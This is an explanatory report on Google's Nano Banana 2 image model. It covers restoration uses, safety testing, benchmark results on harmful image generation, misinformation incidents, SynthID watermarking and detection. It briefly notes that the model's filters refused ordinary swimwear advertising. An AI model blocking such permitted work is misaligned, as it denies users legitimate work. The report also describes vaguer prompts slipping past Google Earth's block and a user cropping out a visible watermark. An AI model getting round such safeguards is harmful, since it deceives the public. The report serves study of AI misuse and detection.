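Nano Banana 2 is a reasonable choice for restoring family photographs if the owner keeps the original scan. A few invented pebbles do no harm in a faded beach scene, but a relative who knew the person should check any restored face. The prompt should say to keep identities, expressions and the rest of the scene unchanged, and to leave black-and-white pictures black and white.

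A four-by-six-inch print scanned at 600 dots per inch has about 8.6 million pixels, while the model's default 1K output has about one million. Generating three 4K versions to compare would cost about 45 cents. If the only damage is a scratch across a wall in the photo, the owner can use a photo editor to copy the repaired strip into the original scan, which leaves every face unchanged.

An archive has a stricter duty to the original. A historian may want to read a shop sign or identify a regiment from its buttons, and a generative model is most likely to alter small details like these. The archive can display a labeled restoration, but it has to keep the untouched scan as the record.

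Surveillance footage is the least suitable material. Yin and colleagues found it among the hardest kinds of damage for every family of models, because it has very low resolution and contains so little information. Investigators usually want the details it lacks, such as a face or a license plate. If a blurred character could be a 3, an 8 or a B, Nano Banana 2 may draw a crisp 8, which hides the uncertainty. The sharper picture contains no new information about the car, and using it as evidence could implicate the wrong driver.

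## Safety testing and recorded misuse

Nano Banana 2 can produce misleading images by accident, such as a restored portrait with the wrong face, and people can also use it to deceive on purpose. Google says it tested the model for safety before release, but the February 2026 model card gives no figures from the content-safety tests. Most of the measurements come from outside researchers, and many concern Google's other image models.

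### What Google did before release

Google DeepMind's model card lists four kinds of safety check. Automated tests and human evaluators monitored the model throughout training and afterward. Specialist red teams looked for weaknesses by trying to make the model break its rules. Evaluators from outside the development team assessed it separately, and Google held ethics and safety reviews before the launch. Google also filtered the training data, and its products have their own safety filters.

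The policies behind these checks name six kinds of content:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as encouragement of suicide or instructions for causing real-world harm
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

None of the six mentions a realistic photograph of an event that never happened, or a forged receipt. Google covers deception in a separate policy for users, which forbids misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices when the aim is to deceive. That rule is hard to build into a model because a prompt for a news photograph rarely shows how the user intends to use the image.

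Without figures, a reader can't tell how many harmful requests the red teams tried, how many succeeded, or whether Nano Banana 2 did better or worse than Nano Banana Pro.

### Severe risks, judged from another model

Google assesses the most serious dangers separately, using critical capability levels. These are points at which a model could add substantially to a risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. For Nano Banana 2, Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, which had reached none of these levels. Google expected Nano Banana 2 to perform similarly and concluded that it was unlikely to reach them either.

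Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the critical level as an early warning.

The inference is reasonable for dangers that depend on knowledge. If Gemini 3.1 Pro can't give complete instructions for the critical stages of making a weapon, an image model built on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash probably can't draw them.

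The Gemini 3.1 Pro results are much weaker evidence about manipulation. That model produces only text, so its results can't show how far generated photographs change people's beliefs. A fake satellite picture of a burning oil terminal can persuade people without any argument. The ordinary content-safety results on the same card also cover only text answers. The critical levels concern severe harm, so even a perfect test of them would reveal little about the risk of insurance fraud or sexualized pictures of classmates.

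### Harmful diagrams, records and posters

The most direct outside test of Nano Banana 2 is *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026). It covers images that look harmless but serve a harmful purpose, such as a diagram of a dangerous procedure, a fabricated record or a fake login page. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medication.

The researchers wrote 669 requests with AI help and kept only those that at least four of five human reviewers approved as clearly harmful in purpose. Three AI judges from different companies then gave each picture two scores from 1 to 5, one for how fully it carried out the harmful request and one for how usable it would be for that purpose.

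| Model | Requests refused, of 669 | Harmful request carried out | Usability for harm | Pictures scoring above 4 for carrying out the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 20 (3.0%) | 4.59 | 3.84 | 62% |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 19 (2.8%) | 4.67 | 3.91 | 71% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17 (2.5%) | 4.84 | 4.06 | 86% |
| Nano Banana | 18 (2.7%) | 3.93 | 3.67 | 25% |
| GPT Image 2 | 36 (5.4%) | 4.93 | 4.20 | 95% |

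The four Google models refused almost the same number of requests, with differences too small to rank them. They differed in how well they carried out the harmful requests. The first Nano Banana fully carried out about a quarter of them, and Nano Banana 2 nearly two-thirds. Better lettering and layout help people make forgeries as well as teaching materials. Across all 11 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, those that followed prompts more accurately also produced more usable harmful pictures.

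The AI judges' scores closely matched human ratings of 300 pictures. But the AI judges and human raters assessed only what a picture appears to make possible, and nobody followed the diagrams or tried to deceive anyone with the records.

The team also tested whether existing safety filters would catch such pictures after a model had made them. ShieldGemma 2, a filter that Google offers to other developers, flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate (5.6% and 5.5%). Google may use different filters in its own products.

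Refusal rates depend heavily on how a request is worded. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) tested the first Nano Banana on 5,940 edits, combining 660 pictures with nine instructions each. The model refused 87.1% of the instructions that openly asked for something harmful, such as amplifying or spreading harmful content. It refused only 2.7% of the requests in FVH-Bench, where the requests were for new pictures rather than edits. Despite that difference, a gap this large suggests that Google's safeguards respond mainly to openly harmful language.

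They respond less to the picture itself. The model refused 24.2% of neutral requests, such as improving the image quality, when the uploaded picture was unsafe. It also refused 20.2% of requests to hide or anonymize sensitive parts of unsafe pictures, edits that would have made the pictures less harmful. Yang and colleagues didn't test Nano Banana 2, so its behavior on such edits may differ.

### False news and real people

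NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested Nano Banana Pro within two weeks of its release. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes the test, which used 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations. Pro illustrated all 30 on the first attempt.

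Thirty prompts are a small sample, but the result rules out strong safeguards against this kind of request. If Pro normally refused one such prompt in ten, the chance of it refusing none of the 30 would be only about 4%.

Nine of the prompts involved public figures, including Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, and Pro made all nine pictures. In three of the 30 cases, it added convincing details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Chomnalez and Rubinson asked for a post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel without naming her, and Pro included her name in an invented social media handle. Cracker Barrel said she had never made the statement and that neither she nor the company had permitted the use of her name or likeness. Google asked NewsGuard for the pictures but did not comment after receiving samples.

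Expecting an image model to refuse every false claim is unrealistic. Without a web search, Nano Banana 2 can't check whether a politician said something last week. Satirists and teachers also have good reasons to picture things that never happened. A developer can more easily restrict particular formats, such as a news broadcast with a real channel's logo and a real anchor. Midjourney, another image generator, blocked all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, according to NewsGuard. That approach doesn't require judging what is true, but it also blocks harmless pictures.

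People can also misrepresent someone by editing an image of them. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, used the first Nano Banana to make two edits that played on existing political suspicions. One put a hijab on the politician Mamata Banerjee, and the other showed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi taking a selfie with the financier George Soros.

Google's tools still made pictures of politicians in October 2026. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) includes a Gemini picture of Trump on a golf course with his political ally Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. The article came out a day after Google released Nano Banana 2.1, so either that version or Nano Banana 2 may have made the picture.

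### Sexualized photographs

In December 2025, WIRED found that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into "bikini deepfakes", often without the women's consent. According to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper that reported the findings, users traded prompts for this in a Reddit thread. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for the sari to be replaced with a bikini, and another user did so. Reddit removed the request and the picture after WIRED contacted the company.

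This is a recorded harm to a real person, but it predates Nano Banana 2, and The Star doesn't specify which Gemini image model users had or give a success rate. In the closest measurement, Yang and colleagues found that the first Nano Banana was more sensitive to sexual content than to any other kind. Across all nine instructions, it carried out 24.4% of the edits to unsafe sexual pictures and 65.2% of those to safe pictures in the same category.

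Bikini pictures are hard to filter because they may look like ordinary advertisements, and the harm comes from a lack of consent, which isn't visible in the image. Stricter filters can also block legitimate work. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum about blocked fashion images, users complained that the model refused ordinary swimwear advertising and even a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Forum posts can't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that Google's filters can be too strict for advertisers and still fail to protect the women in the Reddit thread.

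### Forged documents and photographic evidence

*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tested several image generators in January 2026, including one identified as "Nano-Banana". The generators could imitate the general look of an identity document but not the structure and fine features that forensic checks rely on. Vinogradov concluded that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that could pass those checks.

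The results from FVH-Bench are similar. Fabricated evidence was the least usable of the five kinds of harmful image, with an average score of 3.57 out of 5 across all 11 generators. But many people who ask for a document never examine it closely. A forged passport that would fail a border check might satisfy a landlord who asked for a photo of it by email.

Everyday disputes often depend on photographs that no expert will see, such as those of a cracked phone screen or a moldy loaf. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026) measured how well people can tell real photographs of this kind from generated copies. The team collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food and receipts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a description of each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, producing 1,200 fakes.

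The 136 participants came from many backgrounds and were not required to have forensic training. Each saw ten real photographs and ten fakes and could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Excluding the unsure answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. They mistook 34.6% of the fakes for real photographs and 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes.

The researchers gave the same pictures to four general AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. These never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the better generators:

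| Generator | Fakes that people caught | Fakes that the AI models caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Nano Banana | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen Image Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

Participants called 48.5% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures fake, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than chance. That slightly understates participants' ability. They also called 35.8% of real photographs fake, so someone who couldn't see any difference would have called about 36% of Pro's pictures fake. Participants suspected Pro's pictures more often than that, but still far too rarely for a court or an insurer to depend on their judgment.

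Mistakes also varied with the subject. People rejected 51.3% of the real receipts as fake and missed 29.1% of the fake ones. With damaged electronics, they rejected 31.2% of the real photographs and missed 43.1% of the fakes. Slower answers were less accurate. The slowest fifth were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the fastest fifth.

The participants saw small pictures and couldn't zoom in, as is the case on many claims websites. An adjuster with the full-size file might do better. Nano Banana 2 wasn't among the six generators tested, but Google's raters preferred its visual quality to Pro's. Although attractive pictures aren't always realistic, there is little reason to expect its fakes to be much easier to spot.

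Some fraud of this kind has probably happened already. Tan and colleagues cite press reports of customers who allegedly sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. As the study describes them, those reports don't connect the pictures to a Google model.

### One day in Google Earth

The clearest recorded failure involving Nano Banana 2 itself began on 30 July 2026, when Google added the model to the web version of Google Earth. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) invited users to zoom in on a place, press a button and type what they wanted to see, such as Pompeii before the eruption or a cabin on an empty lakeside lot.

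Henk van Ess, a researcher who specializes in checking online material, told NPR that the tool refused none of his requests for images of an Iranian nuclear plant, a bomb crater beside a Gaza hospital, a crash on an Amsterdam street and refugees near the US-Mexico border. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR's own reporters easily made pictures of a flooded US Capitol and of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes placing a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one.

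Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every picture had a watermark. According to BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, BBC Verify found that slightly vaguer prompts got past the block. A day after the launch, Google withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails", saying people had shared screenshots of pictures that appeared to break its rules. It also said that the generated pictures had never appeared in the main Google Earth view for other users.

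These testers typed short, plain requests rather than clever attacks, and the results were believable largely because of the real satellite picture. A safety test of a model in one product may not apply to another, because a burning island that would be ordinary on a film poster looks like evidence on a map that investigators use to verify news.

It is less clear whether anyone used the tool to deceive. Hong (2026) wrote in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout* that users were making false images for disinformation, but two of his examples, the Iranian nuclear plant and the refugees at the border, match van Ess's tests. The OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) lists the case as an incident with actual harm. An AI wrote that assessment, which doesn't identify anyone who was deceived.

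Van Ess also warned that once everyone knows such a tool exists, an official can dismiss a real photograph of an atrocity as AI-generated.

### Fakes in circulation

Fact-checkers have traced a number of widely shared pictures to Google's tools, usually by finding Google's invisible watermark. Several date from the months after Nano Banana 2 became the Gemini app's default:

| Date in 2026 | What the picture appeared to show | Who checked it |
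|---|---|---|
| March | A missile with a message about victims of Jeffrey Epstein, added to an older photograph | The Quint, India |
| April | A destroyed US base in Kuwait | Full Fact, United Kingdom |
| April | The leader of Taiwan's KMT party on a visit to Nanjing | Annie Lab, Hong Kong |
| April | Rodrigo Duterte's children with hundreds of ambulances | VERA Files, Philippines |
| May | A huge crowd at a march in Britain | Full Fact, United Kingdom |

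These pictures reached the public with false claims attached, so they are evidence of misuse, not only of what a model can do. They don't prove that Nano Banana 2 was responsible. The Quint and Annie Lab (2026) found a watermark, and VERA Files (2026) examined a picture with a Gemini logo, but both marks identify Google's tools in general. The fake in Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* appeared in April, when Nano Banana 2 was the default, so that model is a likely source. The crowd image in Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) had been online since at least February, so an older model may have made it.

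The watermark also doesn't distinguish a wholly invented picture from a real one that someone has edited. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that OpenAI adopted the watermark in May 2026, so a later picture that carries it may not have come from Google's tools.

A man who made a viral picture of the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, told the news agency AFP that he had used Nano Banana Pro and cropped out the visible watermark, according to *Fact-Checkers Expose AI Fakes of Maduro Capture*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reports.

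A fake can also distort an event that really happened. Early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Tehran Times published a picture of what it said was a wrecked US base in Qatar. NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* reported that the picture was an old Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, altered with AI. NPR reported that the fake appeared to involve Google's AI, and that real satellite pictures later showed damage to the base, though not the damage in the fake.

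### How common misuse is

Zhu and colleagues chose their test requests to cover many kinds of harm rather than to match what people usually ask for. The 3% refusal rate on those requests therefore doesn't show how often people with bad intentions succeed, or how many such people there are.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed incidents and experiments up to October 2026 and concluded that public reports can't be used to measure how common misuse of current models is. Fact-checkers mostly examine pictures that have already spread widely, so a fake receipt sent to one shop is unlikely to reach them. Google's watermark also makes its pictures easier to trace than those from models without one, which could make Google's share of misuse look larger than it is.

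Gemini was producing more than 150 million images a day in August 2026, so even rare misuse would matter. If one image in a million were made to deceive, that would be over 150 a day, far more than fact-checkers could investigate.

Wu and colleagues recommend checking the claim instead of relying on the picture. A shop that checks its bank account for the payment before sending the goods won't lose money to a fake payment screenshot, whichever model made it.

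## Watermarks, content records and detection

Google labels pictures from Nano Banana 2 in two ways so that people can find out where they came from. SynthID is an invisible watermark in the pixels. Content Credentials are a signed record, attached to the file, of how the picture was made or edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Sharing a picture online often removes its Content Credentials but usually leaves the SynthID watermark intact.

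### How SynthID works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthID as two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After an image model finishes a picture, the encoder adds a watermark by changing the pixels very slightly. The decoder scores how strongly a picture seems to contain the watermark, without needing the original or the prompt. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use the same watermark for all its image models.

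During training, the decoder receives marked and unmarked pictures that the developers have altered in everyday ways, for example by compressing or cropping them. The developers adjust the system to reduce two kinds of mistake, within a limit on how much the encoder may change a picture:

minimize: missed marks + false alarms

subject to: difference between the original and the marked picture ≤ a set limit

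A higher limit would make the watermark easier to detect but also easier to see. Pictures with little detail, such as a logo in two flat colors, are especially hard to mark invisibly.

After training, Google chooses a threshold for the decoder's score. With a lower threshold, the decoder detects more marked pictures but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000.

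The pattern can also hold a short coded message, which could distinguish between Google's models, but the Gemini app's standard answer doesn't include the model's name.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials might record that Google's AI generated a picture and that someone later cropped it in another program. The software that writes the record signs it with a secret digital key, and other programs can check the signature. If someone changed the record to show that a camera took the picture, the signature would no longer match.

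Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a signature should break when someone alters the signed material, while an AI watermark should survive alteration.

Content Credentials can be added to photographs as well as AI images. Google's Pixel 10 phone adds them to photographs as it takes them, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026). A valid record can therefore support a claim that a picture came from a camera, which SynthID can't do.

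Google began adding Content Credentials to Nano Banana Pro's pictures in November 2025. When Nano Banana 2 came out, Raisinghani said that using a watermark and Content Credentials together would show "not just if AI was used, but how". Nano Banana 3 also uses both, as Keverenge reported.

### From the Gemini app to a screenshot

Suppose a woman uses Nano Banana 2 to make a realistic picture of a fox asleep in a supermarket cart. She downloads the file, which has both marks, and emails it to her brother as an attachment. The attachment is an exact copy, so it has both marks too.

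X strips the Content Credentials from uploaded files. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, checked 200 AI-generated pictures collected from X and found no Content Credentials in any. The SynthID watermark should remain after upload because it is part of the picture itself.

A stranger then takes a screenshot of the post and sends it to a local newspaper. The screenshot is a new file with no record of where the fox picture came from, and the picture may be smaller. The watermark usually survives this too.

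A reporter uploads the screenshot to the Gemini app and asks whether Google AI made the picture. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises cropping the screenshot closely around the picture first. The app should report that it found SynthID, which means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the picture, but it can't show her any Content Credentials.

The reporter still doesn't know whether the fox is invented, because a real photograph brightened with Nano Banana 2 would also carry SynthID. The original file's credentials could settle this by showing its editing history, so she should try to get that file.

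If she does, the app may still call the credentials invalid. Someone may have tampered with the file, but there can also be an innocent cause, such as another program changing the picture without updating the record or using an older version of the standard that the app doesn't support.

### Compression, resizing and other changes

Gowal and colleagues measured how well SynthID-O, a version of the watermark that Google offers to partner companies, survives common image changes. They resized 10,000 photographs to 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 kinds of change, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting. They set the average false-alarm rate at 0.1% under the severe changes. The table shows the share of marked pictures that the decoder detected. WAM, a competing watermark, did best overall after SynthID-O.

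| Kind of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | WAM, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 100% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.0% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.1% | 56.0% |
| **All 30 changes** | 99.98% | 99.7% | 83.4% |

The image-quality group presumably includes compression, and the spatial group cropping and rotation. SynthID-O handled each group almost perfectly. Combined changes were harder, and at the most severe setting the decoder missed about 19 in 1,000 watermarked pictures. The combined test is probably the closest to what happens when people repeatedly crop, filter and repost a picture.

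These are Google's own results for a partner version of the watermark, so they are only a rough guide to SynthID's performance on Nano Banana 2's images. Ali notes that outside researchers have done little to test SynthID's accuracy. Google's advice is also more cautious than the table. Google warns that heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate, and asks people to upload the best copy they have (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

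### Who can check a picture

The Gemini app began checking pictures for SynthID on 20 November 2025. Kohli and Richardson (2025) report in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Google had marked more than 20 billion items by then. By 26 February 2026, people had used the feature more than 20 million times, or about 200,000 times a day. Rijo reports that the total reached 50 million by 19 May, when Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. By October, people were making a million checks a day.

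Even a million checks a day is less than one for every 150 pictures Gemini was producing a day in August. The figures also don't show how many checks found a watermark or how many answers were correct.

The app began reading Content Credentials in May 2026. Google's help page lists the feature for the website and the Android app, with iPhone support to follow. The limit is about ten image checks in any 24 hours.

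Google also has a separate website for checking for SynthID watermarks (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Journalists and researchers tested it for more than a year before Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the site reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join them.

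The Gemini app recognizes only Google's SynthID marks, and OpenAI's checking website recognizes only OpenAI's. If the fox image came from ChatGPT, the Gemini app wouldn't find a SynthID mark, but the public detector might. The public detector doesn't read Content Credentials, so a careful reporter would use both the Gemini app and the public detector.

Users have to sign in to the detector with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The site deletes an uploaded file after the check but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours, which may concern people with confidential pictures.

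OpenAI announced its use of SynthID on 19 May 2026. It explained in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that taking a screenshot of an image, resizing it or changing its file format can destroy its Content Credentials, while a watermark is more likely to survive but holds less information.

### Why a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph

A watermark check can miss many AI pictures. In a study published in July 2026, Ali used OpenAI's tool to check 200 pictures that people had posted on X as the work of GPT Image 2 between 21 and 28 April 2026, while OpenAI was introducing SynthID. The tool found the watermark in 36 pictures but not in the other 164, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph.

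The watermark first appeared in pictures posted on 25 April. It was in none of the 145 earlier pictures and 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. Some of the other 19 may have been made a few days before people posted them, or may have lost a watermark. The tool raised no false alarms on 200 real photographs, but with a sample of that size, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8%.

A picture may also lack a readable mark because it came from a company that doesn't use SynthID. According to Google's help page, very simple pictures may not have enough detail to hold the watermark, and a small edit may not leave a detectable one. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Generation* that research has shown people can deliberately remove invisible watermarks of this kind.

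Google's help page is inconsistent about what a missing SynthID watermark means. It says that if the app finds no watermark, Google's AI didn't make or edit the picture, but further down it says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, is more careful. It says not to treat a negative result as proof that a person made the picture.

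A negative result is still useful because it lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 suspicious pictures, 50 of them AI-generated, and the detector finds a watermark in 30 of those 50. Of the 70 pictures with no detected watermark, 20 are AI-generated. The chance that a picture in this group came from AI is therefore 29%, down from 50% before the test. That is still much too high for the paper to print the picture without checking its source.

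Missing Content Credentials are even weaker evidence, because many genuine photographs never had them. Susser and colleagues argue that people could treat a missing record as suspicious only if cameras and editing programs added one to everything.

They think watermarks are better for measuring how much AI material a whole website contains than for judging single pictures. A website could track whether the share of marked pictures was rising, even if it missed some. But a jump in that share might only mean another company had started using the watermark, as OpenAI did in April.

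### Detectors that examine the picture itself

When a picture has no readable mark, an investigator can use software that looks for other signs of AI. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on 1,950 photographs edited with the first Nano Banana and 1,950 unedited ones. Each detector's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen edited photograph as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unedited one. No existing detector scored above 58%, and guessing would score 50%.

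The team then trained a small AI model on about 14,000 of Nano Banana's edits and the same number of unedited photographs. It scored 93.1%. When it had to classify each picture as edited or unedited, it caught 60.1% of the edits and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the photographs.

That false-alarm rate is too high for routine screening. If a newspaper checked 10,000 pictures from readers and 100 of them were edited, the model would catch about 60 edits and wrongly flag about 386 genuine photographs, so only about one in seven flagged pictures would be an edit.

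Conventional forensic detectors scored even higher after similar training, between 98.7% and 100%. But all the trained detectors had mostly learned to recognize Nano Banana's output, which differs slightly from the original photograph even where it looks unchanged. They still flagged the output after the researchers undid the visible edit. When another AI model edited the same photographs, the small model's score fell to 66.9%, and the forensic detectors scored between 41% and 70%. A detector trained on the first Nano Banana might therefore do poorly on Nano Banana 2.

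File size and compression could have revealed which pictures were edited, so the researchers shrank every picture by 5% to 25% and compressed it. The scores therefore already account for moderate resizing and compression. When the researchers removed the remaining processing differences between the edited pictures and the photographs, the small model's score fell to 88.0%, and that of TruFor, one of the trained forensic detectors, from 99.1% to 96.4%.

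People can also ask a chatbot whether a picture looks real. Salamon and colleagues tested six AI models on 50 photographs of faces and 350 generated faces, including 50 each from Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 (presumably the first Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified the generated face 82.5% of the time on average when shown it beside a real one. This test has no false-alarm rate because every pair contains a fake. It is also easier than a reporter's usual task of judging a suspicious picture on its own.

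In a separate test on pictures from Google's models, Gemini was 10% less accurate when the pictures contained a SynthID watermark. It was evidently judging them by their appearance rather than reading the watermark. The Gemini app does check for SynthID, but Kohli and Richardson explain that its answer also draws on the model's own reasoning. A clear statement about SynthID in the answer is therefore better evidence than Gemini's opinion of visual details such as the lighting.

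Requiring at least two tools to flag a picture can reduce false alarms. Ali ran four detectors and OpenAI's SynthID check on the 200 GPT Image 2 pictures and 200 photographs. At least one of the five tools flagged 98% of the AI pictures, but also 28% of the photographs. At least two flagged 91.5% of the AI pictures and only 2% of the photographs. The photographs dated from 2014 or earlier, so the false-alarm rate could differ for photographs from modern phones, which process images heavily.

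### Labeling laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Susser and colleagues say the article takes effect in August 2026, but models already on sale by then, including Nano Banana 2, may have longer to comply. The exact date matters little for Nano Banana 2's pictures, because Google has used both marks since the launch.

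A machine-readable mark informs viewers only if someone checks for it and displays the result. According to PPC Land, YouTube automatically adds an AI label when it detects SynthID or C2PA data, and the uploader can't change that label. Other websites can't run every upload through Google's public detector, because its terms ban automated bulk checks.

In the United States, the Trump administration revoked a 2023 order that told government agencies to develop labeling standards, but some states, including California, have continued with their own measures.
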